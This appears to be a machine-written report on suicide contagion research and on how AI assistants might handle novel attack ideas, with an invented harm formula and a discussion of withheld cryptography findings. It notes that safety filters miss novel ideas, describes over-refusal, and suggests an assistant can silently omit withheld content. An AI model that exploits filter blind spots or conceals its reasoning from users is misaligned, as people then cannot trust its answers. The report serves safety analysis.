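# Copycat effects and how AI assistants should discuss new methods of attack

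## The question and the background it needs

A copycat effect, or contagion, is a rise in a type of act caused by people learning of an earlier example. Researchers have studied it most closely in suicide, where news of one death sometimes precedes others, and less closely in mass shootings, hijackings and product tampering. The World Health Organization and many national bodies publish guidelines that ask journalists to report such stories with care, especially when describing the method. AI assistants now receive questions on the same subjects, and the companies that build them have to decide which answers to allow.

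Suppose a user asks an assistant how somebody might attack a crowded public place. The user gives no reason, and could be a novelist, a security guard or a person with a grievance. The assistant could reply with one general sentence about an approach, Method A, that no attacker has ever used. The sentence contains no instructions, quantities or materials, so a check for dangerous technical content would find nothing to remove. But the user now has a new idea, and so does everyone else who gets the same answer. If the answer does harm, the harm comes from the idea's novelty, meaning how few of the people who might act on it had already thought of it. A developer would then need a rule for novelty as well as one for technical detail.

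Researchers cannot hand out new attack ideas and count the attacks that follow, so the nearest large body of evidence is research on suicide and the press. That research also bears on how to write about suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) describes guidelines that advise against discussing specific methods, because a reader at risk may adopt the method in the story. This report follows that advice. It names no suicide method, site, substance or dose, gives no working detail of any attack, and leaves out a study's title where the title names a method. A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or find a line for another country through the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

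### Werther, Papageno and imitation

The copycat effect in suicide after media reports is called the Werther effect. The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), which found that suicides in Britain and the United States increased immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide, mainly in the areas where the story ran. Werther, the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe, dies by suicide. Rumours soon spread that readers across Europe were imitating him, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. Phillips noted that nobody at the time established that the imitations had happened, and there is still little evidence that the novel set off a large wave of suicides.

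For most of the intervening two centuries, scholars doubted that imitation mattered much. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted in *Suicide* (1897) that some individuals are open to suggestion. But he thought imitation too rare to move a society's suicide rate and saw no use in forbidding newspapers to print such stories, as *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) recounts. Durkheim also argued that a publicised death might only hasten others that would have happened anyway. This objection is serious, but it can be tested. If a story merely brings deaths forward, a dip should follow the rise, because the people who died early are missing from the later counts. Phillips rejected Durkheim on both points, holding that the effect reached national scale and included people who would otherwise have lived.

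Stories about people who coped with a crisis can have the opposite effect, a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts known as the Papageno effect. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) named it after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved, until three boys remind him that he has other ways to respond. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, they statistically sorted 497 articles on suicide, published over six months in Austria's 11 largest newspapers, into four types. Only one type preceded a fall in suicides on average, and it consisted mostly of articles about people who had thought of suicide but found another way to cope.

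Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues offer several mechanisms by which news stories about suicide may affect readers' behaviour. Readers may identify with the person who died, more easily if that person was famous or admired. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem an ordinary way of dealing with trouble. And a report that describes a method raises its cognitive availability, meaning that the method comes to mind more readily as an option. These mechanisms can operate together in a newspaper story about a celebrity, which makes them hard to separate. In the case of the user and Method A, there is no earlier attacker to identify with and no repeated coverage, so any effect the answer has must come largely through availability.

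### How researchers measure imitation

Researchers can rarely tell from a single death whether imitation played a part. Instead, they compare the number of deaths after a story with the number they would have expected without it, and the result depends heavily on how they estimate the expected number.

Phillips estimated how many suicides to expect in a given month by averaging the counts for the same month in the years before and after. Using the same calendar month removes seasonal effects, and averaging the two years removes a steady trend. For example, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan died by suicide on 1 November 1965, and the United States recorded 1,710 suicides that month. It recorded 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652, so the excess was 58. One month proves little, so Phillips repeated the calculation for 33 suicides reported on the front page of the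 *New York Times*, and found a rise after 26 of them and a fall after seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, 26 or more rises out of 33 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Later studies usually express the comparison as a rate ratio, the rate of an event after exposure divided by the rate expected without it. Suppose researchers expect 200 suicides in a region in the four weeks after a story, and 220 occur. The rate ratio is 220 / 200 = 1.10, or 10% more deaths than expected. For November 1965 it is 1,710 / 1,652, about 1.04. If the two periods differ in length, researchers first convert the counts to rates. For example, 110 deaths in two weeks is 55 a week and 400 in the previous eight weeks is 50 a week, so the rate ratio is again 1.10.

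Chance alone can produce a ratio of that size. If deaths occur independently, a count that averages 200 will typically vary by about 14, the square root of 200, so an excess of 20 in one region over one month is not unusual. Reviewers therefore pool many studies. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues did this and found an average rise of 13% in suicides after reports of a celebrity's suicide.

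The same arithmetic works for a single method. Suppose that 40 of the region's 200 expected deaths would have been by Method A (here a method of suicide), and that the actual number was 60. The rate ratio for Method A is 60 / 40 = 1.50. Researchers call such a rise a method-specific effect. If the region recorded 220 deaths in all, total deaths rose by the same number as deaths by Method A. If it recorded 200, as expected, the most likely explanation is substitution, meaning that the story led about 20 people to use Method A instead of another method.

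A before-and-after comparison can rest on very few data points. An interrupted time series uses a long run of daily, weekly or monthly counts. Researchers fit the trend and seasonal pattern, then check whether the counts depart from them once the story appears. Of the 31 studies that Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues reviewed, 20 used this design. Ten made before-and-after comparisons across several places or several stories, and one made a single such comparison. The median study followed deaths for 21 days. The reviewers acknowledge that none of these designs can establish cause.

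One reason is that newspapers have more suicides to report when suicides become more common, so deaths can increase coverage as well as the reverse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) measured both directions in Taiwan between 1998 and 2002, for a method that was then new there. Each newspaper item about the method was associated with 16% more deaths by that method the next day, and each death with 31% more items the next day. If both figures are right, deaths and reports increase each other, and a simple correlation between the two would overstate the newspapers' contribution. For all other methods combined, each death was associated with about 4% more coverage, but coverage had no detectable relation to the next day's deaths.

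Timing helps to establish the direction of causation. Phillips had only monthly figures, but could still check whether the excess deaths came after the story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess deaths in that month and the next fell in the month of publication. When it ran in the second half, the share was 47%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the story came first.

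Marzano, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour*, used a formal version of this check, the Granger causality test. Here, it tests whether data on past news items improve a forecast of deaths based on past deaths alone. In seven years of data from one location in the United Kingdom, news about that location did improve the forecast, but the correlations were weak. The strongest, for weekly coverage, was 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in weekly deaths.

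Despite its name, the test cannot establish causality, since a third factor that affected the news first and the deaths a little later would produce the same result. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) raised a related doubt about Phillips's results. It extended the data to 1977 and again found a rise after prominent suicides, but suggested that the business cycle might explain it, because more prominent people may die by suicide in a downturn, when the national rate is up anyway. Phillips had already answered a general form of this objection. If some social condition were driving a wave of suicides, the publicised death should fall in the middle of the wave, but the stories came before it. The rises were also larger the more days a story stayed on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, which an economic downturn would not obviously explain. A slump lasting a year should also have raised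 the count in the month before publication, and Phillips found no excess there. The business cycle may account for part of the rise, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

Over longer periods, the order of events is weaker evidence of cause. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* found that, in what is now Austria, an increase in low-quality reporting on suicide came before the nineteenth-century increase in suicide. That fits a media effect, but much else changed in Austria in those decades.

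Such correlations are not necessarily causal. In the Austrian newspaper study of 2010, suicides rose slightly after articles that printed contact details for a support service, but the contact details probably did not cause the rises. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues point out that articles of this type tended to set expert advice among alarming material, and that a study of regional rates cannot show what any individual read.

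A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who reads which story. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* notes that researchers have run a few trials of the Papageno effect, but with suicidal thoughts as the main outcome. A trial that counted deaths would need an enormous number of participants, and no one could defend running it on coverage they expected to do harm. The evidence on whether coverage increases deaths is therefore observational and will probably remain so.

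### How developers set an assistant's conduct

A company that builds an assistant usually writes a policy for how the assistant should behave, with firm rules for some subjects and general principles for the rest. On violence, a typical policy forbids help with planning an attack and permits history, journalism, fiction and safety advice. Most of the difficulty lies in getting the model to follow the policy, because writing it does not by itself change the model.

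Training is the main way a policy shapes an assistant's answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which will include accounts of many well-known attacks. Developers then train it on example conversations that contain the kind of answer they want. Next, the model produces several answers to one question, a grader (a person or another model) scores them against written criteria, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting model has tendencies that may not match the policy in cases nobody foresaw. If graders cannot apply a criterion consistently, the model will not learn it consistently. If they mark down harmful answers but never needless refusals, the likely result is over-refusal, in which the assistant withholds harmless answers or leaves out their useful content.

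Many developers add filters that run separately from the assistant. A filter is often a smaller model that classifies the user's message, the assistant's answer or both, and blocks or flags anything that resembles a forbidden category. Filters work best on material with recognisable features, such as instructions for making a weapon. The sentence about Method A has few such features, and a filter trained only on known attacks would have had no similar examples.

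Training can produce responses other than refusal. The assistant could decline the question about the crowded place outright, but it could also first ask what the user is working on, discuss in general terms an attack that has been public for decades, or explain how venues protect their visitors. It could help a novelist with the characters and the aftermath while keeping the method vague. These alternatives give the user something without spreading a new idea. A rule about novelty would apply mainly when the assistant volunteers an attack idea that the user did not bring up, and it could leave most of the other answers unaffected.

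## What novelty, technical detail and attention each add to the risk

A rule about volunteered ideas depends on separating the harm an idea does from the harm its details do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Information Hazards* (2011). He catalogued information hazards, which he defined as risks from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He did not try to estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His categories can therefore show what kind of risk a sentence about Method A creates, but not how large the risk is.

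### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example of an idea hazard is the idea of building a bomb around a fission reaction, which might be enough guidance for a "suitably prepared developer" who can work out the rest. He adds that just showing that something is possible can help others by making them more likely to try it and succeed.

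An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data that is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary who wants the most effective way to do harm has to look through many possibilities, and anyone who singles out a few potent ones shortens the search. Defenders can do this by accident, since a good public analysis of a country's worst vulnerabilities is also useful to its enemies. Bostrom therefore rejects the argument that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

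*Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI models on dangerous subjects without publishing the answers, cites evidence that a non-state group put effort into biological weapons only after its enemy had repeatedly expressed concern that they were easy to make. The general idea of such weapons was already decades old, but the warnings gave the group a reason to choose them over everything else it could have tried.

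A template hazard comes from presenting a model that people imitate, sometimes without noticing. Bostrom's main example is bad role models, among which he includes the Werther effect. He repeats the doubtful story about Goethe's novel, but he also cites Phillips and later studies. In a related category, the evocation hazard, a vivid description can set off psychological processes that dry prose about the same event would not. An assistant's one-sentence answer about Method A contains little except the idea, but a full scene written for a novelist could add a template and a vivid account.

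Later writers adapted these categories to machine learning and tied them to the skill of the person who might misuse the information. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) adds product hazards, which are finished software that someone with minimal technical ability could use to do harm. Data hazards mainly help people who already have some technical ability. Attention hazards help people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their purposes, such as a fraudster who had not thought of using voice cloning. But publicity about misuse may also persuade others to build defences, so the paper does not recommend silence in every case. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) proposes rating dangerous research separately for the size of the harm, how soon it might come, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need and how widely people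 are aware of it. A rule about novelty needs to keep awareness and skill separate in the same way.

Less of this analysis has covered language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) adopts Bostrom's definition of information hazards and mentions that telling a person how to exploit somebody or cover up a crime could make those acts easier. Its section on information hazards is mainly about private or sensitive facts that a model leaks or infers. An attack idea that a model puts together itself also fits the definition if the attack would work, but it is not a leak, because it may not have come from any document.

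### New to whom

An idea may be new to the user, to people who intend harm, to the general public or to the whole world, and it is often new to some of these but not others. If a student asks about an attack that made headlines decades ago, the answer is new to the student, but people who intend harm have had decades to learn of it. If a user describes a method they devised alone, it may be new to the world, but the user already has the idea. The assistant could still do harm by supplying details or by repeating the idea to somebody else.

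Specialists may know an idea that the public has never considered. Engineers who assess stadiums, for example, might have described a weakness for years in reports that few outsiders read. A grader who searched the literature would find the idea and could reasonably mark it as known, even though almost nobody with a grievance has thought of it. An assistant trained on those reports could pass the idea to thousands of people. The group that took up biological weapons had similarly lacked an idea that any military specialist knew.

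People with bad intentions can also know a technique before the public does. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can place public posts so that AI search tools cite them. The researchers published their results partly because commercial providers already supported this kind of manipulation, so would-be manipulators could buy or observe the know-how. But they withheld the templates for generating content and other tools that would have made misuse easier. In effect, they judged that the idea was hardly new to would-be manipulators but the working detail was still worth protecting.

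Of the four groups, people with intent are the ones whose knowledge determines the harm. An idea's novelty can therefore be defined as the share of people with intent, among those an answer reaches, who would not otherwise have considered the method, even if they had once read about it. Under this definition, a widely published idea can still be novel. The definition also covers much of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because a reminder can lead someone to consider a method they had forgotten.

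Nobody can survey would-be attackers about which methods they already know, so a developer would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether attackers have used a method and how widely the press covered it. A method's presence in a model's training data is a poor sign, because that data includes far more specialist writing than any attacker is likely to have read. An idea that is routine there may be unknown to nearly everyone who would misuse it.

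### A formula for the added harm

The formula below is this text's own illustration, not an established model. It estimates how much harm an answer adds by giving people an idea they lacked:

**added harm = N × u × a × c × (1 − s) × L**

The table applies it to two invented attacks, using invented values. Method A is easy to carry out, while Method B is very hard but would do a thousand times as much damage.

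| Factor | Meaning | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | people with intent whom the answer reaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| u | share of them who lacked the idea | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | chance that one of these people adopts it | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | chance that a person who adopts it can carry it out | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| s | share who would have done equal harm anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L | loss per act, in arbitrary units | 1 | 1,000 |
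| **Added harm** | | **1.8** | **0.036** |

For Method A, 900 of the 1,000 people lack the idea. Nine of them adopt it, and on average 4.5 can carry it out. Sixty per cent of those would have done equal harm another way, which leaves 1.8 additional acts.

Novelty enters the formula through u. If an attacker used Method A and the press covered it for months, u might fall from 0.9 to 0.05, and the same sentence from an assistant would then add 0.1 units of harm instead of 1.8. Technical detail enters through c and matters much less for Method A. Half of the people who adopt the method can already carry it out, so even perfect instructions could only double the harm. An answer that left out every instruction but kept the idea would still add at least 1.8 units, because the idea is what most potential attackers lack. The closest real example is the product tampering that followed the 1982 Tylenol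 murders, which also needed little skill.

Only one in 100,000 people who adopt the idea of Method B could carry it out, so the bare idea adds a fiftieth as much harm as Method A, even though each act would be a thousand times worse. Instructions good enough to raise c to one in 1,000 would multiply the harm by a hundred, to 3.6.

Instructions also help people who already had the idea, whom the formula leaves out. We can count them by replacing u with 1 − u, and c with the amount by which the instructions raise it. If Method B is so famous that only 10% of people with intent lack the idea, mentioning it adds just 0.004 units of harm, but the instructions add about 3.6 through the 900 people who already knew of it. This is a good reason for policies on weapons to concentrate on technical detail, although a policy based only on detail will miss Method A.

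The result for Method B depends heavily on c, which nobody can know precisely. If c were one in 2,000 instead of one in 100,000, the bare idea would do as much harm as Method A. One trained specialist among the 1,000, with an even chance of success, would raise the average that far. It is therefore safer to estimate the harm separately for specialists and for everyone else, then add the results. Specialists are more likely to have had the idea already, which lowers u for them. But Bostrom's point about the prepared developer still applies, because a bare idea about a very hard attack can be very useful to a few people.

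The factors also affect one another. People probably adopt a method more readily if it looks easy, so a and c tend to rise together. Attention can raise N, because repeated coverage reaches more people, and it can raise a, because a public warning from an expert suggests that the method works. The remaining factor, s, covers substitution, and some of the best evidence on it comes from studies of new suicide methods. If everyone who adopted Method A would otherwise have done equal harm, s would be 1 and the idea would add no harm, however novel it was.

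The formula leaves out benefits. The security guard who asks about a crowded place may use the answer to protect people. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to carry on as though it did not exist, because the information may do far more good than harm. A developer would have to weigh the added harm against the benefits, and a figure as low as the one for a bare mention of Method B would rarely justify withholding anything useful.

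### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) recently disclosed a discovery but withheld its technical details. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said that each company had independently found existing mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which the internet relies while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They did say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

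Withholding the methods mainly protects c, because few attackers could find the weaknesses on their own. In mathematics, though, the boundary between idea and detail is less clear than in a physical attack. An expert might need only a short hint about the general approach, so keeping the methods secret protects the idea as well as the details. The companies gave no specific reason for withholding the timelines. One plausible reason is that outsiders could use them to judge how much work the discoveries took and decide whether to attempt the same.

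Leaving out the names of the algorithms lengthens the attacker's search. An attacker who does not know which algorithm is weak has to divide effort among several, and may never consider the right line of attack. This omission therefore protects u and a more than c. It is also harder to maintain, because defenders need to know what to replace. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published guidance telling operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

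Outsiders started guessing from that guidance within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noted which methods the agency wanted operators to look for and which it still allowed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Ryan Hurst was less confident in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the permitted alternatives, and the agency might have repeated them without any new attack. The omission left experts uncertain but did not stop them from narrowing the search.

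Withholding the names also harmed defenders. Christopher Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that people panic without solid information, and that a rushed replacement of encryption is more expensive and disruptive than a planned one and can take important systems down. Withholding the methods harms defenders less, since they can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it, but it prevents independent experts from checking how serious the weakness is. On this evidence, the case for withholding the methods is stronger than the case for withholding the names.

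Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew of the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can say. If the NSA did know, the discoveries were new only to the public and most attackers, and another country's intelligence agency might have made them too. Withholding the names and methods would add little protection against an agency that already knew of the weaknesses, though it could still protect against everyone else.

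Anthropic made a different choice a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) named two algorithms, a digital signature scheme and a reduced version of a very widely used cipher, and described better ways to attack them. The findings were new and included technical detail, but they did not affect any system in use. In the formula, L was close to zero, so neither the novelty nor the detail could add much harm.

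In the December case, the companies did reveal that the weaknesses exist and that AI models had been involved in finding them, which is the kind of demonstration Bostrom warned about. An earlier case suggests how much such a demonstration can give away. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney describes finding a way to carry out quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography with a tenth of the computing resources. In March 2026, his team at Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify that a result exists without seeing how it works. Google Research explains in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the aim was to avoid giving "a roadmap for bad actors".

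Almost exactly two months later, a researcher in France published a construction with similar costs, slightly better on one measure. (Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney took part in the work and gives the date of the French paper.) Gidney thinks that announcing a secret drew people to a very small field, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. His team's earlier papers also contained the key ideas, so the proof was not the only clue. He now favours publishing openly, which may suit a field where defenders need to plan years ahead. That approach is harder to apply to Method A, because anyone who hears the idea can act on it at once.

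Bostrom had similarly argued that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea suggest that it is valuable, and that a book often finds more readers after a government tries to ban it. An assistant can usually avoid this problem because it does not have to announce what it leaves out. If it tells a user that it has thought of an effective new attack but will not describe it, it reveals that such an attack exists and invites the user to keep looking. It can instead answer the question about the crowded place with general advice on protecting visitors and never mention Method A, so that the user does not learn that anything was withheld.

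## How much media reports raise suicide rates

In Phillips's 1974 study of front-page suicide stories, suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 months, but the typical rise was small. American suicides rose by 2.5% after stories that only the *New York Times* put on its front page, and by 3.3% after stories that also made the front page of the *New York Daily News*, which sold more than twice as many copies. Across all the stories, Phillips counted 2,034 more suicides than expected in the month of publication and the month after, or about 58 per story.

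A few deaths had much larger effects. In the month after Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, suicides rose by 12% in the United States and 10% in England and Wales. Phillips also used British data to check whether press coverage was responsible. British suicides rose by an average of 13.5% after the two stories that the *London Daily Mirror* put on its front page, and fell by an average of 2.7% after stories that made the front page in America but not in the *Mirror*. But the two *Mirror* stories were about Monroe and Stephen Ward, a central figure in the Profumo political scandal. British readers would have cared more about these deaths than about the others, however their newspapers had covered them.

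Phillips tested several other explanations. If grief caused the rises, suicides should also increase when a president dies, but they rose after five presidents' deaths and fell after three, which could easily be chance. He also found no evidence that coroners who had read about a suicide were classifying more doubtful deaths as suicides. There was no matching dip in the months after each rise, so the stories had not simply brought deaths forward by a month or two, though Phillips conceded that they might have brought some forward by more than that.

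Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, later used daily figures and found that suicides rose only after a television news story, probably for no more than ten days. Hittner re-analysed the data from two classic papers and found only partial support for the Werther effect. Marsden, in *Operationalising Memetics*, objects that Phillips drew conclusions about individuals from national totals, an error called the ecological fallacy. Interviews offer some evidence about individuals. Gunnell and Biddle (2020), in *Suicide and the media*, cite studies in which survivors of serious attempts said media reports had influenced their choice of method.

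### The 2020 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into an average, with more weight on the more precise ones. For theirs, published in the *BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues looked for studies that compared suicides before and after reports of real deaths, with a follow-up of two months at most. They found 31, judged 20 of them to be at moderate risk of bias and 11 at serious risk, and used only the 20 in their main analysis. Some of the 20 contributed to more than one of these results:

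| Coverage and outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity suicide, all suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 | 28 days |
| Celebrity suicide with the method reported, suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 | 28 days |
| General reporting, all suicides, for each additional article | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 | 1 day |

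The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Even its lower end, 8%, is a substantial rise after a celebrity's death. Gunnell and Biddle calculate that a 13% rise would mean about 70 more deaths in the United Kingdom, where 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018. By comparison, suicides rose by about 6% in the global financial crisis of 2009, although that rise lasted longer.

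The 13% average is a poor forecast for any particular death because the results varied widely. About 84% of the variation between the 14 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers and by 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people would not have recognised. The increase was the same in studies of one celebrity and studies of several, probably because researchers who chose a single death tended to choose a very famous entertainer.

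The estimate of a 13% rise may also be too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found fewer results near zero than they would expect from a complete set. They saw no such gap among the studies of the same method. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the actor and comedian Robin Williams. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only the best of the three, the rate ratio fell to 1.10, and it was also 1.10 when they added the studies at serious risk of bias. A rise of about 10% is probably a safer estimate.

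Older reviews counted how many studies found an effect, and their totals differ widely. Domaradzki found harm in 69 of 108 papers, no effect in 16 and mixed results in nine. An earlier review of 55 studies, which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe, reported an effect in only 36%. These counts give small, imprecise studies the same weight as large ones and don't measure the size of the effect, so the meta-analysis is the better guide.

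None of these reviews can separate the effect of a celebrity's fame from the effect of the coverage. Gunnell and Biddle point out that a popular person's death gets more coverage and also matters more to readers, so suicides might rise even if every newspaper were restrained. One way around this is to study the suicides of people who were not famous. In *The Impact of Hyper Media Coverage on Suicide*, Gundlach and Stack examined New York City in 1913 and 1914, when newspapers covered ordinary people's suicides spectacularly, and estimated that the coverage led to 89 additional deaths. This suggests that very heavy coverage can do harm without a celebrity, but the study covers only one city, more than a century ago.

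### The deaths that followed Robin Williams's

Williams died by suicide in August 2014, and the press reported the method in detail. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, fitted a model to monthly American figures from 1999 to July 2014 and used it to forecast the rest of the year. The model predicted 16,849 suicides between August and December, and the actual number was 18,690. The excess was 1,841 deaths, a rate ratio of 1.11. (The paper gives the increase as 9.85%, which is the excess divided by the actual number of deaths instead of the expected number.)

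Deaths by the method Williams used were 32% above the forecast (5,547 against an expected 4,194). Deaths by all other methods were only 3% above it (13,143 against 12,743), so the method he used accounted for about three-quarters of the excess. Because deaths by other methods did not fall below the forecast, these totals show no sign that people switched from other methods to his.

The total excess of 1,841 deaths is less certain. Suicides stayed near the top of the model's forecast range throughout 2015, long after most of the coverage had ended. The national trend may have become steeper at about the same time for unrelated reasons, in which case the forecast was too low and part of the excess had nothing to do with Williams. Phillips's method of averaging the years before and after gives a lower figure, because it includes the high count for 2015. For August 2014 it puts the excess at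 257 deaths, compared with 417 from the model. However, the model's forecast for the same months of 2013 was accurate, and a change in the general trend would not obviously increase one method of suicide so much more than others. Most of the rise in that method was probably due to imitation.

The excess was largest in September, at 586 deaths, and had fallen to 204 by December, so it lasted much longer than the ten days Bollen and Phillips suggested. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*. They adapted a type of model used for infectious diseases and fitted it to American suicide figures and calls to a national crisis line. They estimated that the rate at which suicidal thoughts and acts spread between people rose sharply after Williams's death and returned to normal within two weeks. The number of people with suicidal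 thoughts stayed high for longer, so some deaths came later. They found a similar pattern, with roughly half as many excess deaths, in 2018 after the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died three days apart.

Shaman and colleagues assume in their model that 10% of suicides come from contagion in ordinary times, which is near the top of the range in research on youth suicide clusters. They report that changing their fixed assumptions made little difference to the results, but they do not regard the figures as a definitive measurement. They also mention that after Williams's death, suicides rose in Canada and Australia but not significantly in England and Wales.

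### What the null result for general reporting rules out

General reporting ranges from accounts of individual deaths to discussions of suicide as a subject. Its rate ratio of 1.002 measures the change for each additional article, usually over the next day. The 1.13 for celebrities compares periods with and without a famous death, so it includes all the coverage that came with the death. Because the two figures measure different things, the lower one doesn't prove that general reporting is harmless.

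The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.008, so an average additional article is unlikely to raise suicides by more than 0.8% over the next day or so. But ten additional articles would together raise suicides by about 8% if each had an effect of that size, or by 2% if each had the effect in the central estimate. The result therefore doesn't rule out a meaningful effect from a great deal of coverage.

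Some articles may also be much more harmful than the average. If one article in ten raised suicides by 2% and the other nine had no effect, the average increase would be 0.2%, which matches the review's result. The five studies used broad search terms, so they probably mixed harmful articles with harmless and even protective ones, and none accounted for how well the articles followed media guidelines. Most of the studies also came from one region of the world.

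The meta-analysis could also have missed effects on young people, because it used only totals for the whole population. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined 38 news or feature stories on American national television between 1973 and 1979. In the week after the broadcasts, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, 7% more than the expected 1,555. Adult suicides rose by less than 0.5%. Teenage suicides rose as much after general features about suicide as after news of particular deaths, so a story may not have to describe a particular person's suicide to have an effect. The study covers one set of broadcasts from half a century ago and is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis, but the two results are compatible if teenagers are more susceptible than adults.

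### Fiction

The evidence on fiction is thinner. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only 12 usable studies, six on suicides and six on attempts. Two of the six on suicides were at moderate risk of bias, and together they gave a rate ratio of 1.18 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.27). Both examined young people after the 2017 release of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenager's suicide, one in the United States and the other in Canada. Because the two studies largely measured the same event, anything else that raised youth suicides across North America that spring would have affected both results.

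Only one of the other four studies, which were weaker, found a rise. That rise followed a German television drama about a student's suicide, first broadcast in 1981 and repeated the next year. A study of 15 storylines in American soap operas found no effect, but only two of those storylines featured a fatal attempt.

The results for suicide attempts are also mixed. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) compared the two weeks before and after four films shown on television in the New York area. Attempts by teenagers averaged 14 before the films and 22 after. The later review rated this study at serious risk of bias. The two better studies of attempts gave a rate ratio of 1.33, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 2.09, which is consistent with anything from a modest fall to a doubling.

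Differences in the stories' content may explain some of the disagreement. *13 Reasons Why* showed the death explicitly and presented seeking help as futile, while several older programmes combined suicides with rescues or left the outcome unclear. Viewers could also watch the whole series at once, whenever they chose. Fiction can probably cause imitation, but most of the evidence comes from one series.

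### Stories of people who coped

Two kinds of research support the Papageno effect. One compares suicides after different types of article, as the Austrian newspaper study of 2010 did. *Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) did this on a larger scale, with 6,367 articles available to readers in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. It classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because they reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide along with the method. Another 355 were classed as potentially protective because they included content such as a message of hope or advice on treatment, and mentioned no suicide attempt or death. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off after the harmful articles, fell after the protective ones and changed little after the rest.

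The number of articles makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Hawley and colleagues treated articles published in the same week as independent events, although those articles shared the same count of later deaths, and four years contain only about 208 weeks. The researchers also had to infer each article's overall story from features that an earlier study had recorded for another purpose. An article could count as protective without describing anyone who had coped with a crisis.

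The other kind of research is the randomised trial. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, 172 patients, nearly all in hospital, read either an article about a person who had overcome a crisis or an unrelated article, and answered questions up to a week later. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, followed 299 teenagers for four weeks after they watched a video. According to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*, such stories reduce suicidal thoughts, and a meta-analysis found that vulnerable people benefit most. There is therefore fairly good evidence that these stories reduce suicidal thoughts, but any evidence that they prevent deaths still comes from studies like the one in Toronto.

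### Why people imitate, and what an unused idea could do

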